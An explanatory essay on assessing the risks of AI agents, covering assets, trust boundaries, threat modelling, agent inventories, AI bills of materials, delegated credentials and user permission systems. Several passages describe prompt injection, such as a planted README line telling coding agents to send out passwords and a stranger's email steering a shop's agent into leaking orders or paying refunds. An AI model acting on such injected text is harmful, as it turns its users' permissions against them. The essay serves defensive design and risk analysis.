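# Assets and trust boundaries in risk assessments of AI agents

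## What are assets and trust boundaries, and what does an AI agent change?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. People use agents to edit code, answer email and fill in forms, so an agent usually holds some of its user's permissions and can do damage with them. A risk assessment of an agent starts with a list of assets, meaning anything whose loss, disclosure, alteration or misuse would cause harm, including data, credentials and the power to act. It also lists trust boundaries, which are the places where content, authority or stored state passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. Security engineers developed both ideas for ordinary software, such as a web shop.

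### The vocabulary, in a web shop

Suppose a shop sells shoes online and keeps its customers' card details in a payment database. The card details are an asset, and so are the shop's ability to take payments and its reputation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists nine definitions of *asset*, some of which also include a capability, a function or a reputation.

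A threat is something that could happen to an asset, such as a thief copying the card table. NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* counts human error, failing equipment or software, and disasters as sources of threat, as well as hostile attacks. An administrator who deletes the card table by mistake is therefore a source of threat, and so is an agent that does the same.

A vulnerability is a weakness that makes a threat possible. Suppose the shop's search box inserts whatever a customer types directly into the command it sends to the database. A customer who types database code instead of "boots" can change the command so that it returns card numbers. Engineers call this SQL injection, after the language that databases use.

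A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, sorts controls into five types, and the shop could use all of them. A preventive control sends the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the text can never become part of the command. A detective control raises an alarm on odd queries. A containment control denies the search page's database account access to the card table. A corrective control repairs altered records, and recovery controls cover reading the logs, revoking passwords and telling the customers.

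Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. NIST splits likelihood into the chance that someone attempts an attack (or that an accident happens) within a stated period and the chance that harm follows. In its guide, NIST gives no formula for combining these and cautions that risk assessments are often not precise measurements. Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place.

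The shop has at least two trust boundaries. One is between the customer's browser and the shop's server, because the shop cannot control what a browser sends. Another is between the web pages and the payment database, because most of the site has no reason to read card numbers.

Engineers define trust boundaries differently. In 2008, Adam Shostack placed them where the two sides operate at different privilege levels (*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*). Microsoft's blog post *threat modeling once again* uses a looser definition, in which a boundary exists wherever one component doesn't trust another, even if both have the same privileges. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling* (2006), acknowledge that boundaries are perhaps the most subjective part of the exercise, since trust depends on the purpose. Truong-Le and colleagues use a still broader definition that covers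 any movement of content, authority or state between entities with different privileges or trust assumptions. Agents need this broader definition because a web page can change what an agent does, even though the page has no privilege level to compare.

A trust boundary on a diagram shows where somebody ought to be checking, but drawing it does not defend it. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* reports that people inside Microsoft make a similar distinction, and that "security boundary" has come to mean a trust boundary the company has robustly defended for a long time.

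### Risk assessment, threat modelling and the four questions

A risk assessment identifies threats, vulnerabilities, harms and likelihoods so that someone can decide what to do. The Map function of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) involves similar work for AI systems in general. A threat model is narrower than a risk assessment. It is a structured account of what could go wrong in a particular system, by what path, and what is done about it. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a NIST draft, class their own type of threat modelling as a form of risk assessment.

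In practice, threat modelling is good at finding attack paths but weak at quantifying them. Shostack describes how Microsoft added a scoring scheme called DREAD to its method because people felt that a method "obviously" needed one. DREAD used numbers without defining their scales, so its scores could be mistaken for calculations when they were judgements.

Most modern threat modelling follows four questions, which Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words like this:

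1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

People often change "working on" to "building", and the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, ends with "a good enough job". Shostack has some sympathy for "good enough", which helps beginners, but he resists "building" because it can lead teams to analyse the whole product, including finished parts, where changes are expensive and arguments drag on. He would rather have the team behind a phone app study the app and leave the server to the people who run it.

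This advice is sensible for ordinary software but fits agents less well. Giving a finished email agent access to a calendar is a small job, but afterwards a stranger's email can affect the calendar, through a path that neither part contained before. Hernan and colleagues noted in 2006 that threats frequently appear only when systems are joined, because joining them breaks assumptions that each part relied on. Shostack acknowledges these "compositional threats" but worries that chasing them produces ever larger analyses that nobody can act on. Assessors of agents probably have to accept some of that burden, because connecting systems is most of what agents are for.

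### The data flow diagram

The usual answer to "What are we working on?" is a data flow diagram, which shows a system's outside parties, processes, data stores, data flows and trust boundaries. Such diagrams are older than threat modelling. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) gave Microsoft's product teams six categories of threat to check at the design stage, known as STRIDE, and in the years that followed Microsoft made the diagrams part of its threat modelling. By Shostack's account, the company chose them because they are easy to understand and because so many attacks follow the flow of data. Microsoft added the trust boundary to the four standard elements, and its training page *Data-flow diagram elements* covers all five.

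| Element | Symbol | What it stands for | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Rectangle | A person or system outside the designers' control | The customer |
| Process | Circle | Running code | The checkout program |
| Data store | Two parallel lines | Data at rest | The payment database |
| Data flow | One-way arrow | Data moving between the other elements | A card number on its way to the database |
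| Trust boundary | Dotted line | A change in the degree of trust | The line between browser and server |

The first diagram of a system usually leaves something out. Hernan and colleagues work through the example of a fictional company that collects sales files from its staff and analyses them on a server. Their first diagram includes a database that nothing reads, because the customer never mentioned a reader. Someone must read the data and could leak it, so they add a reader to the diagram. They also replace everything they had drawn on the salespeople's laptops with plain external entities, because an attacker there can ignore the company's software, so the details of that software don't protect the server.

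### Inside an agent

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a convenient example because its code is public and one of its engineers has described in detail how it works (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

An AI agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. The software around the model, which Bolin calls the harness, sends it input and carries out the actions it requests. The input includes standing instructions from the developer and the user about how to behave. It also includes descriptions of the tools, which are functions, programs or services that the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. Codex has tools for running commands on the user's computer, keeping a plan and searching the web, and users can add more.

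All this text has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount that the model can handle in one call, including its own output. Many agents also have a memory, which stores information and retrieves it later, sometimes in a different session. The agent runs on a machine with files, a network connection and often passwords or keys. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment, may limit which of the machine's files, programs and networks the agent's actions can reach. In Codex, the sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex itself supplies, so tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

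Agents connect to many of those outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for giving agents access to tools and data sources. Its specification distinguishes the host (the AI application), the clients (connectors inside the host) and the servers, which offer tools, data and ready-made prompts. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers now download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year.

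Bolin follows a single request through the loop. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness assembles a list for the model: the tool descriptions, the standing instructions, a note on what the sandbox allows, the current folder, and finally the request. OpenAI's server adds its own system message. The model answers with a tool call, a command to display the README. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the earlier text, and sends it all back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a message to the user instead. By then the main result, the edited file, is already on disk.

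That text has several authors. OpenAI and the user each wrote some of it. If the user has connected an MCP server, whoever runs the server wrote the descriptions of its tools. After the first tool call, the text also includes the README, so whoever last edited that file is an author too. When the user sends a follow-up request, the harness includes the earlier conversation, so the model receives the README's contents again.

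### Actions chosen at run time

In the web shop, a programmer wrote the code behind every arrow on the diagram, so somebody can check the diagram against the code. Shostack lists this among Microsoft's checks on a finished threat model. An agent's code contains the loop and the list of tools, but not the sequence of actions, because the model picks each action while the agent is running. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, uses this to define agentic systems. Roughly, a system is agentic if a language model can influence what it does next. One arrow from Codex to its command tool therefore stands for any command that the computer will accept. The set of arrows can also change, since an MCP server may alter its list of tools during a conversation.

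Agents share some risks with older software. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg were already worried that macros, small programs inside Office documents, could leak the reader's data. But a diagram of an agent has to show what the agent could reach with its tools and permissions, including through flows its designers didn't intend.

Alglave also sees an opportunity to add controls here. Her example is an agent that renews her grandmother's passport. The model only proposes steps, and other components fetch the old passport, fill in the form and file the application. Each handover is an explicit interface where a designer can restrict the information the model receives or run a check before anything takes effect. A language model on its own has no such interfaces. Trust boundaries are useful to an assessor because they show where checks can go, provided that someone adds them.

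### Data that acts as an instruction

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the model follow the text's author instead of the user or operator. Suppose an outside contributor to the project above had added a sentence to the README asking coding agents to send a file of passwords to some address. Codex opens the README because the user's request requires it. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction, its next tool call sends the file.

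Truong-Le and colleagues trace prompt injection to a confusion of instructions and data within the model's context. The same confusion caused the problem in the shop's search box, but the shop could fix it by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database could not mix them up. No equally firm fix exists for language models. Codex labels each item in the initial prompt with a role, and Bolin gives the roles' order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. These labels indicate how much weight an item should have, but they do not stop the model from acting on text that should have none. Alglave observes that language models can disregard their instructions and that the line between content and instructions is not apparent to them. She lists an enforceable separation between the two among the things that agents may still need.

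Truong-Le and colleagues stress that hostile text can do harm long after it enters a system. For example, an agent may read a planted sentence on a page, save it to memory, and act on it in a later session.

Either change would be less risky alone. A model that reads hostile text but has no tools can give a bad answer, but a person may still catch it. An agent that picks its own actions but reads only its user's words can make mistakes, but no outsider is steering it. Together, the two changes give an outsider who can get a sentence in front of the model some chance of choosing the agent's next action, which the agent carries out with its user's permissions.

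## Which assets does an AI agent system have, and how are they found and ranked?

Suppose the shoe shop has an agent answer its customer email. The agent reads each message, looks up the order, writes a reply and can refund up to $200 without approval. The card details and the shop's reputation are still assets, but the agent adds others, some of which don't seem worth stealing.

| Asset | In the shop | Characteristic harm |
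|---|---|---|
| User and business data | Customers' addresses and orders | One customer's address ends up in a reply to another |
| Credentials | The key to the order system | Someone copies the key and uses it without the agent |
| System instructions | The text with the refund rules | One altered rule affects every later conversation |
| Model weights and settings | The choice of model and version | A swapped model behaves differently |
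| Memory | Notes on past complaints | A false note misleads the agent weeks later |
| Tool definitions | The description of the refund tool | The model calls the wrong tool, or the right one at the wrong time |
| Source code and files | Scripts that connect the agent to the shop | Altered code runs with the shop's permissions |
| Computing budget | The monthly allowance for model calls | A flood of long emails uses it up and customers get no answer |
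| Logs | Records of messages and tool calls | Nobody can reconstruct an incident |
| Power to act | Sending email, paying refunds | The agent pays a fraudster |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The shop rents its model, so the provider has to protect the weights and the shop can protect only its settings. A company that trains its own model has to protect both.

The model uses tool definitions to choose which tool to call, even though they look like documentation. Anyone who can edit a refund tool's description can therefore influence when the agent issues refunds.

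Logs can leak, since they hold copies of whatever the agent read. They can also record too little to be useful. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) scored 13 open-source agents on whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident afterwards. Coding agents did best, averaging 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer from retrieved documents averaged 21.0.

### The power to act

An inventory of data stores will miss the agent's power to act, because that power isn't stored anywhere. Suppose a fraudster uses an email to get the agent to refund $150 for shoes that nobody returned. The shop loses $150, even though the fraudster never saw the customer database or the key and the payment log correctly shows a refund. The definition of an asset therefore has to include misuse.

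A list of software components doesn't help much either. Dutta and Moharir point out that it may show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can email outsiders without approval.

Listing each power separately is useful because the harms differ. An agent that sends email can make statements on the shop's behalf and leak its data. Payments cost money, deletions destroy records, and strangers may copy a published page before the shop can take it down. Powers can also be riskier in combination. Letting an agent read customer records is fairly safe if it can only show them to staff, but much less so if it can also email any address. Once a power is listed, someone can check whether the agent needs all of it, and perhaps lower the refund limit to $50.

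### The asset-centric method

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), proposes building a system's threat model starting from its assets. It distinguishes assets that are valuable in themselves from assets that matter because they protect or lead to something else. For example, the key to a database of encrypted personal data is valuable only because it unlocks the data, and a thief needs both the key and the encrypted data.

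The method covers eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, explanations that accompany outputs, datasets, model parameters (mainly the weights), the criteria for testing or monitoring a model, the results of that testing, and hyperparameters (settings such as the model's architecture or how fast it learns). Test results are easy to overlook, but an attacker can learn from them where the model fails.

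It also lists nine capabilities that an attacker might gain over an asset. Four are ways to read it: inspecting all of it, inspecting part of it, inferring its properties indirectly, or only observing when something uses it. Four are ways to write to it: making arbitrary changes, making limited changes, influencing it through something else, or adding material without being able to read the rest. The ninth is withholding the asset from its owner.

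Contributing matters most for agents, because prompt injection requires only the ability to add to the model's input. A stranger who emails the shop can do this without being able to read the rest of the input. In general, control over a part gives weaker control over the whole. Someone who can rewrite a tool's description only contributes to the model's input, and someone who controls the entire input only influences the output.

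In practice, a team works like this:

1. List the AI assets at each stage that the team controls, which might include data collection, training and deployment.
2. For each asset, go through the weaknesses that could affect it and write down which capability each would give an attacker.
3. For each component from elsewhere, such as a rented model, write down what an attacker might already have done to it, and justify that assumption. Records of its origin, the producer's reputation, or years of use and study by others can justify a milder one.
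4. Break each known attack down into the weakest capabilities it requires.
5. Compare the attacks with the notes from steps 2 and 3. An attack is in scope if the notes satisfy every one of its requirements. If they don't, record which requirement failed.
6. Choose controls, which need not sit where the weakness is.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate this with a filter that blocks offensive adverts. An attacker could plant examples in the filter's training data so that it classifies any advert with a certain faint pattern as harmless. The attacker must be able to both contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the adverts that the filter later checks. An attacker who can do the first but can't buy advertising space gains nothing, so the team can mark the attack as out of scope and explain why.

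The method needs some additions to suit agents. The eight types mostly describe the data in and around a model. They don't include credentials, and they cover the power to act only as tool requests, a kind of output. The paper itself goes beyond the eight types for a coding agent, listing shell access (the ability to run commands), file access, a connection to a debugger and package-registry credentials as assets. Another example lists "execute" as something an attacker might gain, although none of the nine capabilities covers it. An assessor can keep the steps but use a longer list of assets and add "misuse" as a tenth capability.

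The comparison in step 5 also has a gap, because it checks that somebody could obtain each required capability but not that one person could obtain them all. A team that follows it literally might combine an employee's access with a stranger's and report an attack that neither could carry out. The paper partly deals with this by advising teams to keep separate notes for different kinds of attacker.

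The paper offers worked examples but no trial, so there is little evidence yet on how well the method works for other people. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) ran a trial of an earlier asset-centric tool, ThreatFinderAI, in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. They asked participants to recreate a threat model that security experts had made for an AI healthcare platform, and concluded that the tool helped participants identify threats.

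### Starting from attacks or attackers instead

Alternatively, a team can start from known attacks, such as those in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The team picks an attack and works out, step by step, how someone could perform it on their product. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that the team has to re-examine the product for each new attack and needs to see inside parts it may have bought from someone else. With the asset-centric method, the team studies the product once and compares each new attack with the same notes.

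One can also start from the attackers, asking who would want to harm the shop and what they could do. This helps set priorities, since a shoe shop has more to fear from refund fraud than from a foreign intelligence service. But it misses unintended harm, such as an agent refunding the same order twice.

The two approaches overlap, because step 4 of the asset-centric method also relies on a list of known attacks. That step will miss a technique nobody has catalogued, but the notes may still show that a stranger can alter something important, which is itself a warning. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend using both approaches where possible, which seems right.

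### Finding the assets

An organisation has to know that an agent exists before it can list the agent's assets. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, suggests keeping an inventory that records where each agent runs, which systems it can access, which credentials it holds, and who approved and owns it. The NIST AI RMF also recommends an inventory of AI systems. According to the National Law Review, a newer NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity is more detailed and covers models, agents, keys, datasets and the permissions of AI features embedded in other products.

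Configuration files are a good place to start looking for assets. They usually name the model, the standing instructions and the connected MCP servers, and sometimes they contain keys that shouldn't be there. Permission grants, which record what each account may read or change, are the next place to look, but an agent may not appear in them. If the shop's agent logs in as the support manager, the records show only the manager.

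A tool manifest lists the tools that a server offers and describes each one. The tools' provider writes these descriptions, so an assessor should compare each one with what the tool's credentials permit. For example, a tool called "look up order" may have a key that can also delete orders.

Network logs can reveal machines that contact a model provider but have no registered agent. The logs rarely show what the agent was doing, so someone has to ask the staff, who also know which data would do the most harm if it leaked. Interviews also reveal things missing from diagrams, such as the forgotten database reader in Hernan and colleagues' example.

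Interviews matter even more for agents that staff installed without approval. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers from March 2026, found that 52% of the workers had used AI tools without approval, often through personal accounts that company permission records don't cover. The most common reasons were that their own account was easier to use and that their team considered it normal. Of all the workers surveyed, 16% had given an AI tool a login or password. Interviewers will probably learn more if they promise that nobody will get into trouble than if they quote the policy.

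Knowing where unapproved agents tend to emerge also helps in finding them. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked 418 IT and security professionals where such agents had emerged. The most common answer was internal automation and scripting environments (51%), followed by language-model platforms with their custom assistants and plugins (47%). Ordinary business software with built-in automation was at 40%, so some unapproved agents may just be features that somebody switched on.

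### How many organisations have an inventory?

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025, and about half said their organisation had some record of its AI agents. Only 21% reported a real-time register, while 32% had records that were not real-time. Another 32% planned to build a register within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

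In the Alliance's January 2026 survey, 82% of organisations had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, which the headline reported as 82% of enterprises having unknown agents. Token Security, which sells agent security, paid for the survey. The figure doesn't flatly contradict the 68% who felt confident that they could see their agents, because finding an unknown agent is partly a sign that somebody was looking.

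Okta, which sells identity software, commissioned a survey in which 52% of workers used unapproved tools, but 90% of executives were confident that they knew which AI tools their organisation used. The workers' figure includes chatbots and writing assistants, so it is not a count of hidden agents. *The State of AI 2026* (2026), Osterman Research's survey of 750 respondents for the software company AvePoint, found that the share of organisations that did not know whether staff used unapproved generative AI rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6%.

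All four sponsors sell security or governance products and benefit from worrying results, so the exact percentages are somewhat suspect. Still, most organisations probably don't have complete, current inventories.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a software product. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, companies can check these lists to see which products contain it. Several groups are now extending the idea to AI.

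In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on what an AI bill of materials should contain. The bill's entries fall into seven groups: the bill itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from a US think tank, count 48 "minimum elements" and object that a list can hardly set a minimum when it is explicitly not mandatory. They also find some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

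The G7 list has entries for the outside services that an agent system uses and for the flow of data between components, but none for how much the system may do alone. The working group considered adding one and acknowledged that it mattered for security, but left it out, partly because countries may handle autonomy differently. Two versions of the shop's agent could therefore have nearly identical bills of materials even if one pays refunds by itself and the other waits for a manager.

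Dutta and Moharir try to measure what existing bills of materials leave out. They scored each kind on 16 features, giving one point for full coverage and half a point for partial coverage. Ordinary software bills of materials scored 1, one type of AI bill scored 1.5 and another scored 2. Their own format, AgentRiskBOM, scored 14. Among other things, it records tool permissions, the scope of credentials, memory, approval steps and the ability to act on outside systems. The margin is weak evidence of quality, since Dutta and Moharir chose the features and no existing format covers 13 of them even partially. But an assessor of agents needs to know most of those 13 things, so the existing formats do omit relevant information.

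*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar "Agent Bill of Materials", which would list an agent's prompts, initial memory, and MCP servers with their permissions. It is still a concept, with no standard or software to support it.

Even a much better format would have limits. Dutta and Moharir's format depends on people declaring tools and credentials accurately. Friedman and Leiserson note that some agents start up for one task, act on somebody's authority, call a few tools and then cease to exist, so a list of components cannot show what the system is doing at a given moment. Many of the largest model companies also treat their training data as a trade secret, so some facts are unavailable. Friedman and Leiserson would have the bill record such gaps as known unknowns, which is good advice for any asset list.

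### Ranking the assets

An agent can easily have dozens of assets, too many to protect equally. Security engineers usually rate an asset by three kinds of harm. A loss of confidentiality means the wrong person reads it, a loss of integrity means someone alters it, and a loss of availability means its owner can't use it. For a power such as paying refunds, a loss of integrity means someone else controls how it is used.

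For agents, it makes sense to add reversibility to the ranking criteria, because an agent can do a lot before anyone checks. The shop can restore deleted files if it has a backup, and it may recover some of a mistaken refund, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

In an invented example, a shop rates each kind of harm from 0 (none) to 3 (a threat to the business). An asset's direct score is its highest rating multiplied by 1 if the shop could undo the harm within a day, 2 if it could undo part of it, and 3 if it could never undo it. If an asset gives access to a higher-scoring one, it takes the higher score.

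| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Reversibility | Direct score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Power to pay refunds | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Computing budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Product photos | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's settings file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The settings file belongs at the top of the list because it contains the key to the order system, which opens every customer record. Without the key, the file would matter no more than the product photos, since anyone at the shop could retype its few lines of text. If the shop replaced the key with a short-lived one that opens only the order under discussion, a thief could expose only one customer. The shop rates that as 1 for confidentiality and still multiplies it by 3, so the file's score would drop from 9 to 3.

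The rule sometimes gives an asset too high a score. If the order system accepts connections only from the shop's own server, a thief needs access to that server as well as the key, just as the thief in the Intel paper needs both the key and the encrypted data. An assessor could reasonably lower the file's score in that case and record the reason.

These scores are judgements, as DREAD's were, and their order is more trustworthy than the numbers. Dutta and Moharir found some evidence for this when ranking whole agents. They scored 13 agents on autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, exposure to the outside, lasting memory and weak governance, then scored them again with a different formula. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", only 46% of the time. A company that requires extra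 approval for every agent labelled "High" could therefore require it for quite different agents depending on the formula.

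## On whose authority does an agent act?

Suppose Maria manages customer support at the shoe shop and asks the email agent to clear the morning's messages. The agent reads a customer's refund request, under rules that the shop's owner wrote, inside software that another company built. All four parties have given the model text, but they shouldn't have equal authority over what it does.

The agent's permissions are delegated authority, passed on by a person, an organisation or another agent. An assessor has to find out both who passed them on and who can steer their use, since these may be different people.

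### Who may instruct the agent

| Role | In the shop | What this party may instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that built the agent | Fixed limits, such as never showing a full card number |
| Operator | The shop | Refund rules and the choice of tools |
| User | Maria | Particular jobs, within the shop's rules |
| Third party | A customer who writes in, or the owner of a web page | Nothing, unless the operator allows it |

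The shop wants the agent to act on some requests from customers, such as cancelling an order that hasn't shipped. The customer's email can trigger a rule the shop wrote, but the email can't change that rule. Roles also depend on the product. If the shop put the same agent in a chat window on its website, the customer would be the user. Someone who runs a coding agent at home is both operator and user.

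Model companies try to teach their models a similar ranking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives instructions different levels of authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and that the higher-level instruction takes precedence when two conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an early 2025 version, lists the levels from highest to lowest as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. OpenAI uses "developer" for whoever builds a product on its model, so in the shop example the word could cover both the agent's maker and the shop.

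The shop's order system never sees this ranking, and checks only the credentials that arrive with a request.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a program that used its permissions for the wrong person. The program was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, around 1977. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX and let it write to files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user typed the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler had permission to change that file even though the user didn't, so the operating system allowed the write, and debugging output replaced the billing records.

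Hardy concludes that the real fault was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and couldn't indicate which one it was using. He finds a problem with each of the obvious repairs. Blocking output to other directories would stop users who have good reasons to send it there. Blocking all output to SYSX could stop users who have legitimate access to files there. Protecting only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed.

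Tymshare added a command to "switch hats", so that the compiler could open a file explicitly on the user's authority and fail if the user had none. But some programs needed more than two hats, and the system also controlled access to things other than files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which both identify a thing and give permission to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who couldn't write to the billing file would have no capability for it.

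Now suppose the shop's agent has all of Maria's permissions, and a stranger asks it by email to send the last hundred orders to an outside address.

1. Maria tells the agent to answer the morning's email.
2. The agent opens the stranger's message, and the model treats it as an instruction.
3. The harness requests the orders, using Maria's credentials.
4. The order system confirms that Maria may read them and returns them.
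5. The agent emails them to the stranger, and the mail system records a message from Maria.

Every permission check succeeds, because Maria is allowed to do all of this and neither system checks who wrote the request.

An agent is harder to fix than the compiler was. The compiler's programmers knew which files it wrote for the user and which for Tymshare, so they could specify in the code whose authority to use for each. A model works from everything in its context at once, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards which sentence led to a tool call. If the model chooses whose authority to use, a hostile email can influence that choice too.

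If ordinary software, rather than the model, chooses which order is under discussion, the short-lived key from the asset ranking would block the stranger's request, because it gives access only to that order. A fraudster could still persuade the agent to refund the fraudster's own order, since the agent needs access to it.

Confused deputies also occur in practice. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) cite a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. They argue that a customer service agent has to serve people with conflicting goals, so no single person's wishes should determine what it may do.

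### Whose credentials does the agent use?

The damage a confused agent can do depends on the credentials it presents when it asks another system to act. For example, an agent might be given the job of refunding a customer, Ms Lee, $90 for order 1042.

The quickest arrangement is for the agent to borrow Maria's credentials. She gives it her password, it logs in as her, the payment system checks her permissions, and the refund goes through. The log shows that Maria paid the refund. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this sharing as already common and criticizes it for leaving a gap in accountability, which is especially serious for financial transactions and health data. The same problem arises when someone runs a coding agent under their own account on their own computer. Borrowed credentials also let the agent do everything else Maria can do.

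Alternatively, the agent can have its own identity. The shop creates an account for it, the agent presents that account's key, and the payment system checks what the account may do. The log now shows that the agent acted, and the shop can switch the agent off without locking Maria out. But if the agent also works for the warehouse manager, its account needs enough permissions for both jobs. The warehouse manager might then use the agent to get a refund that only Maria should be able to order, and the log wouldn't show who asked for it. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent has authority for several purposes and no way to keep them separate.

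The key is a weakness too because, as NIST points out, a fixed key doesn't prove who is using it.

The third arrangement gives the agent its own identity plus a limited token, a piece of data that it presents as evidence of what it may do for a particular person. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a broker that issues tokens for single tasks. In the shop it could work like this:

1. The agent identifies itself to the broker and requests permission to refund $90 on order 1042 for Maria.
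2. The broker checks the request against a ceiling, the most that the shop ever allows this application to do. It should also check what Maria herself may do.
3. The broker issues a token that names Maria and the agent, covers only this refund and expires within minutes.
4. The payment system checks the token and pays, and the log shows that the agent acted for Maria.

The Alliance's version gives each running copy of an agent a unique cryptographic identity and binds the token to it. A thief would need that identity as well as the token, and even then could repeat only one refund.

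Much of the technology for limiting an agent's access already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets people give a program limited access to an account without revealing their password, and an extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows narrower permissions than OAuth's usual categories. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. Consumer agents pose a harder problem, because a business may be unable to tell a customer from an agent that logs in with the customer's password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, warned NIST in March that what organisations have built does not match the fine-grained control people expect.

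Some design questions also remain open. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to handle agents that act "on behalf of" someone, and how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. They posed these questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE.

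The shop has this problem because nobody knows which orders the agent will need until it reads the morning's email. Maria can give it broad access at the start, or the agent can request narrow access as it goes. The broker's ceiling on access is important in the second case because the agent has already read the email, and a hostile message may shape its request.

Booth and colleagues also want to track where prompts and other input came from, so that access rules can depend on the source. The payment system could then require more evidence for a refund that began with a stranger's email. This would help with confused deputies more directly than a better login would.

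The concept paper is a plan for a project, not finished guidance. NIST drew on public comments for its August post, which mostly warns against bad habits. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a follow-up published on October 27, covers design.

### What users choose and what the software enforces

Maria also needs a way to tell the agent what it may do. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, published between 2024 and 2026, that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They sorted the systems by how users state a policy (specification), how the software turns the policy into internal rules (derivation), and how it detects violations (enforcement).

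| Stage | Least user control | In between | Most user control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The user can't state a policy | Plain language, security labels, fixed choices or structured rules | Any policy, including a whole program |
| Derivation | The system ignores the user's input | AI predicts a policy, AI translates the user's policy, or ordinary code translates it | The system uses the user's rule exactly |
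| Enforcement | The system relies on the agent to comply | Tool providers' checks, AI reviewers, AI-written code or ordinary code | The user judges each action |

The same instruction can therefore provide different protection depending on how a system enforces it. Suppose Maria writes "never refund more than $100 without asking me". One system might turn this into code that blocks a $150 refund every time. Another might have a second model judge whether each proposed refund complies, and a clever email might fool that model too. But a model that misreads Maria's sentence could also produce code that reliably enforces the wrong rule.

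Ten of the 21 systems treat the agent as the adversary, assuming that it isn't malicious but may make things up or follow injected text. Six guard against third-party tools, two against outside data alone and one against the agent's provider, with some overlap. Twelve try to protect everything the agent does during a task, while three try only to stop leaks. Six don't define a threat model. Malicious users of a shared agent and attacks that run up the owner's bill get little attention, so a permission system may not address the threat an assessor has in mind.

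Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities: little work for the user, policies with a formal basis, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. Each was present in 11 or 12 systems, but no system had all three. Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

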